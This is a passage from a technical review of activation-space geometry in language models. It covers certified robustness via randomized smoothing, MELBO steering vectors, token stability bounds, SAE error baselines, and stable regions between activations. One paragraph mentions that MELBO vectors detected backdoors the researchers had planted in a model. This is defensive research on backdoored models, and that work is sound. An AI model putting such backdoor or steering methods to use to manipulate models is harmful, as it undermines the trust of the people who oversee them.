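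Curvature does not clearly make random noise more likely to cross a decision boundary in these networks. Paiton and colleagues found that every boundary point they examined bends toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinary networks, the average curvature tended to be away from the image. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from perturbed images, made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the image. All of these measurements concern image inputs, and the geometry around a language model's activations could differ.

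### A guarantee from noise

The strongest argument for random noise is that it can provide a proof of worst-case robustness. The method is *randomized smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee. They start with any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify $x$, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate and returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose. If that class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

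$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the output of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is $0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$. In an ImageNet picture with about 150,000 numbers, the noise itself has a length of about 194. The guarantee thus covers perturbations less than a hundredth as long as the noise.

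This gap again comes from the $\sqrt{D}$ relation. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with a given $p_A$, the one most easily fooled by a given perturbation has a flat boundary perpendicular to that perturbation. With two classes, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the flat-boundary calculation in reverse. In the GPT-2 example, noise of length 1,100 has $\sigma = 40$ and leaves 84% of draws on the original side, so the formula gives a radius of 40.

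The theorem makes no assumptions about $f$, so it also applies when $f$ is the later layers of a language model followed by the choice of the top token. In GPT-2 small, noise with $\sigma = 1$ has a length of about 28, half the typical length of an activation after the first block. If the top token stayed the same in 99% of such draws, the certified radius would be 2.3, or about 4% of the activation's length.

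Even that small radius applies to $g$, not to the original network $f$. A thin region of another class could pass very close to $x$, or even contain it, and barely affect $p_A$. A tiny perturbation into that region would change the output of $f$ but not the majority vote. When the boundary is a single plane, $f$ and $g$ agree and $R$ is the exact distance from $x$ to it, but one cannot tell from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone that the boundary is a plane.

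Getting the guarantee therefore requires using the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times per input and estimates the probabilities from the samples. The guarantee holds with a confidence the user chooses. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of images, and provably right on 49% for every perturbation shorter than 0.5. For a radius of 3, their best classifier was right on 44% and provably right on 12%.

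### Searching for the largest response

Another approach is to search for a damaging direction directly. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, do this with a method known as MELBO. They add a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without specifying what the change should be. In simplified form, the method looks for

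$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\|\theta\|_2 = R}\ \|G(\theta) - G(0)\|_2 ,$$

where $G(\theta)$ is the later activation with $\theta$ added and $R$ is now a length chosen by the experimenter.

For tiny $R$, the solution is the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. The response to a perturbation in this direction is $\sqrt{D/\rho}$ times the root-mean-square response to random noise of the same length, where $\rho$ is the stable rank. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3,072 dimensions, the modified Jacobian described earlier had a stable rank as low as 1 to 3, which gives a factor between 32 and 55.

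For larger $R$, no formula gives the best direction, so it has to be found by training. Random vectors of the same length typically left the model's normal continuation unchanged or only rephrased it, while trained vectors could change what the model did. A vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt made Qwen-1.8B reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%. Mack and Turner also used vectors trained on one clean prompt to detect backdoors they had built into the model.

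The Jacobian gives similar directions with much less computation. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) compared MELBO with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers. The two methods had similar effects on the logits, although MELBO had a modest advantage when the model generated whole answers. So the response to tiny steps can identify directions that still matter at the step lengths used for steering, provided the experimenter does not average over all directions.

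There can be many such vectors. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) started from a MELBO vector and generated more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors, all of which triggered very similar behavior. A single flat boundary could account for 800 such vectors of equal length only if each were at least 28 times as long as the distance to the boundary, because the squared components of orthogonal unit vectors along any one direction add up to at most 1. If the vectors were shorter, the boundary must be curved or there must be several.

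MELBO does not certify that an activation is robust, because training may miss the true maximum and the response it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. A large internal response also may not change the output in a way that matters.

### The Token Constraint Bound

A cheaper measure needs no search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, later published as *How Stable Is the Next Token?*, define the Token Constraint Bound as

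$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to the final activation and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable change in the probabilities, measured as an L2 distance. To first order, no perturbation shorter than $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ can exceed $\epsilon$. If token $i$ has probability $o_i$ and unembedding vector $w_i$, and $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of these vectors, then

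$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|_2^2 .$$

The bound is thus small when likely tokens have widely separated vectors.

This worst-case bound uses the same Frobenius norm that gives the average response to noise. The two differ only in scale, since random noise has to be $\sqrt{D}$ times as long as $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ before its root-mean-square effect reaches $\epsilon$. The bound is therefore $\epsilon/10$ for both networks A and B from the earlier example. This is the exact worst-case radius for A, which has a single sensitive direction, but only a tenth of the exact radius for B.

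The bound also limits how much the probabilities change, not whether the top token changes. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$ and unembedding vectors a distance $\Delta$ apart. Then $\|J\|_F = \sqrt{2}\,q(1-q)\Delta$. At $q = 0.5$ an arbitrarily small step can change the top token, yet with $\epsilon = 1$, the value Liu and colleagues use, the bound is $2.83/\Delta$. A simpler measure is exact for the top token. The logits are linear in the final activation, so the boundary between two tokens is flat, and the activation's distance from it is the difference between their logits divided by $\Delta$.

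Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B show the same problem. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens and of −0.40 with the lead of the top logit over the second, so it tended to be larger when the model was less confident. It rose with the lead only among prompts chosen for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless found the bound useful for choosing prompts. In one comparison, prompts selected for low perplexity (a high probability for the right answer) reached 70% accuracy, which fell to 40% in the worst case when the wording changed. Prompts selected for both accuracy and a high bound reached 72%, which fell to 65%. The comparison does not isolate the bound's contribution, and it tests changes in wording rather than perturbations of the activation.

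A high bound does not mean that the prediction is correct. For one mathematics problem, a prompt with worked examples gave 100% accuracy and a bound of 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" reduced accuracy to zero and raised the bound to 47. With no examples and a different instruction, accuracy was again zero and the bound was 49,450. The first-order approximation can't be accurate at such distances, so the number is better read as a sign of extreme confidence than as a radius. The bound also leaves out how earlier layers damp or amplify a perturbation, because it starts from the final activation.

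## Which directions make a fair comparison?

Whether a network's response to a direction counts as strong depends on the directions used for comparison. Perturbations of equal length can still differ in how closely they follow the axes along which real activations vary, and in how much of the original activation they remove. Early experiments on language models matched length but not always these other two properties, and some of their conclusions weakened once researchers corrected this.

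### Isotropic noise as the baseline

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random noise. Gurnee replaced an activation $x$ in GPT-2 small with either its SAE reconstruction, at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$, or a random point at the same distance, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions over 2 million tokens. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the residual stream errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall systematically in directions to which the model is sensitive.

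Some simple explanations for the gap failed. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but giving $x$ the reconstruction's length without changing its direction had almost no effect. The gap also didn't come from errors accumulating over many tokens, since it remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. But its size varied widely when Gurnee drew 500 random points for each of several tokens. Some reconstructions were no more harmful than a typical random point, while many were far worse.

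The first possible explanation Gurnee listed concerns the baseline. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model mostly ignores 500 of them. Isotropic noise then puts half of its squared length into the ignored dimensions, while an SAE error may lie entirely in the dimensions the model uses. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so the SAE error would have twice the effect of noise of the same length. By the same calculation, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require GPT-2 small to use only about 170 to 350 of its 768 dimensions. Real models don't divide cleanly into used and ignored dimensions, but the example shows that uneven sensitivity could produce the whole gap.

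One commenter argued that the result might even count in favor of SAEs, because an SAE that has learned the model's true feature directions will concentrate its errors on a few features, whereas random noise changes every feature slightly. Gurnee replied that this would make the reconstruction consistently worse than random points, which it was not. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found another difference from random noise, which is that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the SAE's error vector.

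Jack Lindsey reported a test of individual SAE directions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024). Each term in an SAE's sum has the form $f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is a learned direction, or *latent*, and $f_i$ is its strength. Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, he set $f_i$ to zero or doubled it on inputs where the latent was active, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. The model was more sensitive to these changes than to random perturbations, and Lindsey called the SAE directions "levers". He called the results preliminary and acknowledged that isotropic noise was arguably a weak control, because SAE directions probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter most.

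Removing a latent and doubling it move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. But Giglemiani and colleagues note in their summary of Lindsey's results that removal had a significantly larger effect. The Jacobian would not capture this difference if the response were an L2 distance, because $\|J\delta\|_2$ is the same for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Part of the difference may come from measuring the effect by the loss, since doubling a helpful latent can lower the loss. The result also suggests that taking away what an activation contains may matter more than adding to it.

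### Directions toward real activations

In their second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel started from a real activation in GPT-2 small and moved toward either the activation of an unrelated text or a covariance-matched random draw. They gave both directions the same length. The KL divergence left its plateau earlier when they moved toward the unrelated text's activation, whether in a straight line or by rotating at constant length. Isotropic directions had much less effect than either of these two directions.

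Heimersheim and Mendel treated the directions toward real activations as "poor man's feature directions". A real activation should contain perhaps a hundred active features out of some 20,000, so the difference between two of them should involve only a couple of hundred features. Random noise of the same length would be spread over far more features. If the network suppresses small disturbances to each feature, the change concentrated in fewer features should overcome that suppression sooner. They acknowledged in a footnote that moving toward another activation also weakens the features already present, but they left this out of their explanation.

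They also tried blends of one real target and two random ones, recording the angle at which the KL divergence reached 0.5. The network was more sensitive along the direction to the real target than along the blends near it. But this tested only two ways of departing from that direction in a space of 768 dimensions.

### The base activation inside the direction

Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim identified the problem in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Adding a multiple of $b-a$ to a base activation $a$ puts in some of the target $b$ but also takes out some of $a$. They called such directions *difference* directions. As an alternative they proposed *mixture* directions, each the difference between two activations unrelated to $a$. Their experiments compared five kinds of direction:

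| Direction | Formula | Subtracts the base activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | a random unit vector | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | $z - a$, with $z$ a covariance-matched draw | yes |
| Real difference | $b - a$, with $b$ a real activation | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $z_1 - z_2$ | no |
| Real mixture | $b_1 - b_2$ | no |

The size of the subtraction follows from a short calculation. Let $a$ and $b$ have the same length $n$, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Then $\|b-a\|^2 = 2n^2(1-c)$ and $(b-a)\cdot(-a) = n^2(1-c)$, so the cosine between the difference direction and the negative of the base activation is

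$$\frac{n^2(1-c)}{n \cdot n\sqrt{2(1-c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}} .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, this cosine is 0.71. Its square is one half, so half of the direction's squared length goes into erasing $a$. For an isotropic direction in GPT-2 small, the average share along $a$ is 1/768, and the direction is as likely to strengthen $a$ as to weaken it.

Erasure's share of the squared length depends on the choice of origin. After the first block of GPT-2 small, activations have a typical length of 56 and lie about 40 units apart, which implies a cosine of roughly 0.74 and an erasure share of only about 13%. But much of that similarity comes from a component that all activations have in common, which carries no information about the particular text. Giglemiani and colleagues measured the cosine relative to the SAE's decoder bias, a constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction,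 and found an average of 0.42, which gives a share of 29%. Relative to the mean activation $\mu$, two unrelated activations have an inner product of zero on average, so about half of the squared length goes into erasing $a-\mu$, the part of $a$ that sets it apart from the average activation.

Every straight path from $a$ to $b$ erases $a$ in this way, whether $b$ is real, random or built from SAE latents. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the activation is

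$$\mu + (1-\alpha)(a-\mu) + \alpha(b-\mu).$$

Along the path from $a$ to $b$, the distinctive part of $a$ shrinks at the same rate as the distinctive part of $b$ grows. In GPT-2 small, activations 40 units apart have distinctive parts about 28 units long if these are equally long and perpendicular. After 26 units, or 65% of the path, about 10 units of $a$'s distinctive part remain and 18 units of $b$'s have been added. A mixture perturbation of 26 units leaves all 28 units of $a$'s distinctive part in place on average. It would have to be more than 50 units long to outweigh that part by the same factor.

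Perturbations of equal length can therefore differ in how much they change an activation's content. Gurnee's rescaling control showed that shrinking the whole activation does little harm. The effect plausibly depends on the balance between original and new content, which a difference direction shifts by reducing the original content while adding new content.

### What the mixture directions changed

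Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every token position in 16,000 text sequences, about 2 million tokens. They plotted the average KL divergence against the length of the perturbation. Difference directions had a larger effect than mixture directions, both for real activations and for covariance-matched draws. Covariance-matched mixtures had a larger effect than isotropic noise, so matching the covariance matters even when the direction does not subtract $a$.

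They reproduced the earlier finding that real difference directions have a larger effect than covariance-matched ones, but the gap nearly disappeared with mixture directions. Repeating the experiment on 15 million tokens gave the same results. Lee's forum write-up (2024) adds that real mixtures remained slightly more effective at every layer, and that difference directions beat mixture directions at layer 2 as well, though only minimally when measured by L2 distance.

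Lee and Heimersheim concluded that subtracting $a$ had probably influenced the original result. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result because the difference "may be largely explained by the baseline effects" they had found.

But the subtraction cannot explain the original gap by itself, because both directions being compared included it. Covariance-matched draws have the same mean and average squared length as real activations, so moving toward either kind of target should remove about the same amount of $a$. In the rotation experiment the amounts are exactly equal, because a rotation by a given angle leaves the same share of $a$ whatever the target. Rotations toward real activations still left the plateau earlier.

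In one version of their experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues made a more precise comparison by moving each activation from its base to its target in 100 equal steps, so that after any given number of steps the same share of the base remained, whatever the target. The jump in the output, again taken as the steepest point of the L2 curve, came on average 52% of the way to a real target and 65% of the way to a covariance-matched one. Real targets therefore have a larger effect even when the same share of the base has been erased.

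The mixture results count more clearly against the feature explanation. If real directions were effective because they concentrate their change on a few features, adding $b_1 - b_2$ should disturb the model noticeably more than adding $z_1 - z_2$, but the difference was slight. A real target seems to have its distinctive effect mainly when it replaces $a$. The two activations may then compete to influence the later layers, with a real activation taking over sooner than a random one. This would fit both sets of results, but no experiment here tests it directly.

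Mixture directions are not a perfect control either. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of features, $x \approx k + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, the constant cancels in a mixture:

$$b_1 - b_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(b_1)-f_i(b_2)\right]d_i .$$

A feature active only in $b_2$ now has a negative coefficient. Subtracting it from an activation that never contained it may not correspond to anything the model represents, so part of every real mixture may be little better than noise. This could hide an advantage of real directions. The averages also hide differences between the individual curves, in which Lee and Heimersheim found the ordering of the directions less clear.

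### SAE errors and latents against the new baseline

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison. SAE reconstructions again changed the predictions far more than isotropic noise of the same length, but mixture directions came much closer to the reconstructions' effect on average. At layer 6, the covariance-matched mixtures and the SAE errors had nearly the same effect, for SAEs of widely differing sparsity. At other layers, the SAE errors were sometimes more harmful than the mixtures and sometimes less, and Lee's write-up does not explain the variation.

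This removes most of the reason to call the errors pathological. The new baseline may still be too strict on SAEs, because when an SAE misses an active feature, its error subtracts that feature from the activation, while a mixture direction subtracts nothing systematically. A control that removed as much of the activation as the SAE error does might disturb the model more than a mixture direction does. But a normal response to the errors shows only that the SAE's mistakes are about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, not that the SAE has found the model's features.

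SAE latents are a simpler case. Lee and Heimersheim chose latents that were inactive in the given text, so they could add one without subtracting the base activation. Every group of latents had a larger effect than isotropic noise, as in Lindsey's experiment. Some groups had a larger effect than covariance-matched mixtures, and others had a smaller one. The effect was larger for SAEs that use fewer latents per activation. Latents from these SAEs might be closer to features the model uses, but they might also just lie closer to the axes along which activations vary most.

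At similar sparsity, the latents of purely *end-to-end* SAEs had the weakest influence on the model's output of the three types tested. One would expect them to have the strongest, because end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the output rather than only to reproduce the model's activations. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these latents spread more evenly over all directions, including ones that the model largely ignores.

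The errors of end-to-end SAEs also had little effect up to a length of about 50 units, after which the KL divergence rose sharply. Lee's write-up suggests that training exploits the space outside the typical range of activations. An SAE could then do well on Gurnee's test despite large errors, because those errors point in insensitive directions.

### Targets built from SAE latents

Giglemiani and colleagues built complete synthetic activations and moved real activations toward them, rather than adding one latent. If an activation is a "bag" of latents with no further structure, a synthetic activation with a suitable number of latents at realistic strengths should be as good a target as a real one.

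They tried several recipes on GPT-2 small, each starting from the list of latents active in the base activation:

- The simplest recipe replaces them with randomly chosen latents of the same strengths.
- The frequency-matched recipe replaces each latent with one of the ten that are active about equally often.
- The structured recipe first picks a new strongest latent that is active about as often as the original strongest one and has a cosine of about 0.42 with it. It then chooses the others so that their cosines with the new strongest latent match those in the base activation.

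A variant of the structured recipe drops the requirement that the two strongest latents have a particular cosine. The table shows the average position of the jump over 1,000 perturbations per target, first as the distance moved (two of the paper's steps make one unit) and then as a share of the path. The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these shares and the one for real targets. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

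| Target | Distance at the jump | Share of the path at the jump | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% | 0 |
| Covariance-matched random draw | 26.2 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 24.9 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 21.7 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Structured, free strongest latent | 25.1 | 54% | 0.17 |

When jumps are measured by distance, the structured recipe matches real activations much more closely than the other recipes do. Giglemiani and colleagues took this as evidence that the geometric relationships between latents matter and that activations are not simply bags of latents. But the structured recipe also places the target closer to the base activation than the random-latent recipe does, and a jump at the same fraction of a shorter path occurs at a shorter distance. Dividing the distances in the table by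 the shares gives path lengths of roughly 39 units for structured targets, 46 for random latents and 40 for real activations.

The advantage disappears when position is measured as a share of the path. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the structured and frequency-matched recipes shrinks, and that dropping the cosine requirement gives the best match. In their table, random latents have a slightly earlier average jump and a lower KS statistic than either of those recipes, although they write that both recipes outperform random latents on this measure. The cosine requirement therefore helps mostly by making the distance realistic.

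All of the synthetic targets were still much closer to real activations than covariance-matched draws were, so even a random set of latents captures something about the effect of real activations that the mean and covariance do not. The better evidence against the "bag" hypothesis is that synthetic activations lack the plateaus of real ones when used as starting points. A good target for a perturbation is therefore not necessarily the center of a plateau. These results come from one layer of one small model, and the steepest point is an unreliable marker when a curve has no clear jump.

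### Matching more than length

Later experiments use stricter controls. For example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim include differences between randomly paired real activations, as does *Finding features in transformers* (2026).

Another option is to match perturbations by their effects instead of their lengths. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests steering vectors that come from the difference between two contrasting sets of examples. One control uses other directions of the same length. Another extracts a vector in the same way after shuffling the examples' labels, which keeps the data and the procedure but removes the contrast. The strictest control uses perturbations that change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the steering vector. This rules out the possibility that the steering vector works only because it disrupts the model more.

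Across 109 combinations of settings, the steering vectors shifted the intended behavior by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the average shift for all three controls was close to zero. Each control distribution had only 20 sampled directions, so the paper treats comparisons with the distribution's extremes as descriptive rather than as a formal significance test.

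## What does a path between two activations measure?

A path measures where the output changes on the way from one input's activation to another's. The two endpoints determine the total change in output, and the path shows whether that change is spread evenly or happens mostly within a narrow zone. In trained language models, researchers have usually found such a zone when the two inputs lead to clearly different predictions.

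### From two prompts to a response profile

A path experiment takes the activations $a$ and $b$ from two prompts and runs the rest of the network on a series of points $x(\alpha)$ between them, as in the earlier example with "very" and "in". Janiak and colleagues use the straight path $x(\alpha) = a + \alpha(b-a)$.

Shinkle and Heimersheim use an arc instead. If $\Omega$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, the points are

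$$x(\alpha) = \ell(\alpha)\left[\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\frac{a}{\|a\|} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\frac{b}{\|b\|}\right], \qquad \ell(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\|a\| + \alpha\|b\|.$$

The bracket turns the direction at a constant rate, while $\ell(\alpha)$ changes the length evenly from that of $a$ to that of $b$. This avoids the dip in length midway along a straight path.

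Janiak and colleagues plot the relative distance $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, where $d(\alpha)$ is the L2 response at $x(\alpha)$. If $y$ is the output at a given point and $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the outputs at the endpoints, Shinkle and Heimersheim's two-sided ratio is

$$\frac{\|y-y_a\|_2}{\|y-y_a\|_2+\|y-y_b\|_2}.$$

The two measures agree if the output moves straight from $y_a$ to $y_b$, but can differ otherwise. Suppose the endpoint outputs are 10 units apart and the output is, at some point, 10 units from each of them. The relative distance there is 1, the same value as at $y_b$, while the two-sided ratio is 0.5.

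The *maximum slope* summarises how abrupt a profile is:

$$\max_\alpha \frac{d'(\alpha)}{d(1)}.$$

The relative distance rises from 0 to 1 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1. Its maximum slope is also 1 if the profile is a straight line, and higher otherwise. The number of points limits the largest slope that can be measured. With 50 evenly spaced points, neighbours are 1/49 apart, so a profile that stays between 0 and 1 cannot show a slope above 49, however sudden the jump.

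### What the endpoints determine

The response profile is easier to interpret with an identity that links it to the Jacobian. If $J(x)$ is the Jacobian at the point $x$, then

$$F_p(b) - F_p(a) = \int_0^1 J(x(\alpha))\,x'(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

Here $x'(\alpha)$ is the path's tangent, its direction and rate of movement. For a straight path, it is $b-a$ throughout. A tiny step along the path moves the activation by $x'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$. The Jacobian at that point converts this into a movement of the output, and the integral adds up these movements.

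The left side does not depend on the path, so every smooth path from $a$ to $b$ gives the same total. A network that barely responds near both endpoints must therefore respond more strongly somewhere between them. Suppose the output of one network changes evenly along the path. The output of another changes slowly for the first 45% of the path, quickly for the next 10%, and slowly again for the rest:

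| Position $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance, even profile | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Relative distance, profile with a jump | 0 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 1 |

The even profile has slope 1 everywhere. The other has slope 0.1 outside the jump and 9.1 within it, so its total change is also 1 ($0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 9.1 = 1$).

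Ordinary activation patching compares only the endpoints, so it would not distinguish these two networks. The derivative at $a$ would distinguish them, but by itself it would suggest that the second network is ten times less sensitive to the change from $a$ to $b$, even though both outputs change by the same amount.

The identity also implies that somewhere on a straight path, a small step toward $b$ must move the output by at least $\|F_p(b)-F_p(a)\|_2/\|b-a\|_2$ times the step's length. But the path measures the Jacobian's effect in only one direction at each point, so the network can be sensitive to steps that leave the path even where the output is flat along it.

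The distance $d(\alpha)$ can also miss changes in the output along the path. If the output circles its starting value at a fixed distance, $d(\alpha)$ stays constant while the output keeps changing. The speed, $\|J(x(\alpha))\,x'(\alpha)\|_2$, captures this movement. Shinkle and Heimersheim approximate it by the distance between the outputs at successive steps. Finlayson and colleagues compute it along a full circle by continuing the constant-length rotation described earlier through 360°. To make the circle pass through a second activation, they rescale that activation to the length of the first and rotate toward it. The output's net change around the circle is zero because the circle ends where it began, but the speed still shows where the output changes fastest.

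### Stable regions in Qwen2 and OLMo

The main evidence from straight paths comes from Janiak and colleagues, who tested three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion).

Janiak and colleagues began with six handwritten pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, three of which they considered dissimilar. In one dissimilar pair, the model predicts "late" after "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he was", but "been" when the last word is "had". The profiles of the dissimilar pairs were nearly flat at first, jumped, and then flattened again. The similar pairs, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", had profiles close to straight lines. The researchers conclude that the activations of dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, while those of similar prompts probably share one.

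Straight profiles are harder to interpret than jumps. In the later experiments, randomly initialized networks also gave nearly straight profiles, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that such networks have no stable regions. A straight profile can therefore mean either that both activations lie on one plateau or that there are no plateaus. The absolute distance $d(1)$ might distinguish these cases, since it should be small on a shared plateau, but normalizing the curve removes it.

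Janiak and colleagues tested the effect of model size using their 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from a dataset of English books. In both model families, the median profile was sharper for larger models. But a median profile could also sharpen without any single pair's profile doing so, if the jumps in different pairs' profiles occurred closer to the same point along the path. They therefore calculated the maximum slope of each pair's profile, and the median of these slopes also increased with model size.

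The OLMo models differ in depth as well as size, with 32 layers in OLMo-7B and 16 in OLMo-1B. Shinkle and Heimersheim later found in GPT-2 Large that boundaries become sharper with more layers between the patch and the measurement, so depth may explain part of the trend in OLMo. It cannot explain a difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28 layers.

Depth may also explain why the profiles were smoother when Janiak and colleagues patched Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer instead of the first. The smoother profiles still had a marked jump near the middle.

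### Sharper boundaries during training

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo models saved at different stages of training. The profiles were close to straight before training and became sharper as it progressed. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The untrained models have the same architecture and were also tested along straight paths, so neither the architecture nor the straight path can produce the jumps without training.

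Training could sharpen the median slope in two ways. Existing boundaries could become narrower, or new regions could form, so that more pairs have a boundary between them. To look for both, Janiak and colleagues examined flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space, each passing through three real activations $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$x(\alpha,\beta) = a + \alpha(b-a) + \beta(c-q).$$

Here $q$ is the point closest to $c$ on the line through $a$ and $b$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ ran from −0.25 to 1.25, so each slice extended beyond the three activations. Janiak and colleagues colored each point by how close its output was to each of the three original outputs, using red for $a$, green for $b$ and blue for $c$.

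Before training, the colors blended smoothly. At later checkpoints, up to 2.75 trillion tokens, the slices had areas of solid color with increasingly sharp borders. In some slices, existing regions also seemed to be splitting, so both changes may contribute. Heimersheim and Mendel had drawn a similar landscape for GPT-2 small, using KL divergence on a plane through three real activations, and it also had plateaus around those activations.

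Such slices cannot show how many regions there are, because each covers only two of OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions, and areas that look separate may connect outside the slice. The colors also combine three different functions, because Janiak and colleagues measured closeness to each original output using that activation's own prompt as the context. They acknowledge that they did not directly estimate the size or number of regions. They argue that the regions are large by counting the gates that switch along a path.

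### Other models and other paths

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but call Gemma a "notable exception". They do not specify the version of Gemma or describe its profiles.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in one version of Gemma, Gemma-2-9B. Small rotations of its layer 2 activations had little effect, as in five other models. However, they rotated toward directions for concepts such as wealth and gender rather than toward another real activation, so their result shows flat zones around real activations but not a jump between two of them. The exception may therefore concern a different version of Gemma or only the path between two prompts.

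Shinkle and Heimersheim reproduced both kinds of profile in GPT-2 Large, with a clear jump for one pair of prompts and a nearly straight curve for another. They used an arc instead of a straight path, the two-sided ratio instead of the relative distance, and the logits instead of the last layer's activation. The jump therefore does not depend on those choices, although two pairs are too few to tell how common it is.

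Finlayson and colleagues ran a larger test than the earlier path experiments and added a control those experiments lacked. They drew circles through pairs of activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured the speed a few layers later. For comparison, they did the same with two kinds of synthetic activations. One kind had the same covariance as real activations. They made the other by shuffling each coordinate among real activations, which preserves the coordinate's mean and variance but breaks its relationship to the other coordinates.

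Between two real activations, the speed typically rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. Synthetic pairs generally had no such barrier. In a test with 128 pairs of real activations, the height of the barrier separated real pairs from synthetic ones well:

| Synthetic pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

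Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. The barrier therefore depends on more than the two points being far apart and having realistic means and variances.

Finlayson and colleagues used a different setup from Janiak and colleagues, which limits the comparison. To isolate the MLPs, they removed the rest of the text in some experiments, keeping only a beginning-of-sequence marker. They also measured the speed after several layers rather than at the end of the model. After a single layer, the speed profiles of real and synthetic activations did not differ significantly.

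### Do the regions match meaning?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions "align with semantic distinctions". In a workshop version of the same work, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues write more cautiously that the regions "may correspond" to such distinctions, and they call the experiments preliminary.

The caution is justified, because the experiments do not separate meaning from next-token prediction. The measured activation comes right before the unembedding, so two activations that lead to very different predictions must give different outputs, whatever the prompts mean.

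The handwritten prompts have this problem too. One of the "dissimilar" pairs ends in "call her" and "call him", which are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. Another pair, ending in "pages of" and "pages in", counts as similar. Janiak and colleagues did not measure similarity independently, and six pairs are too few to settle the question.

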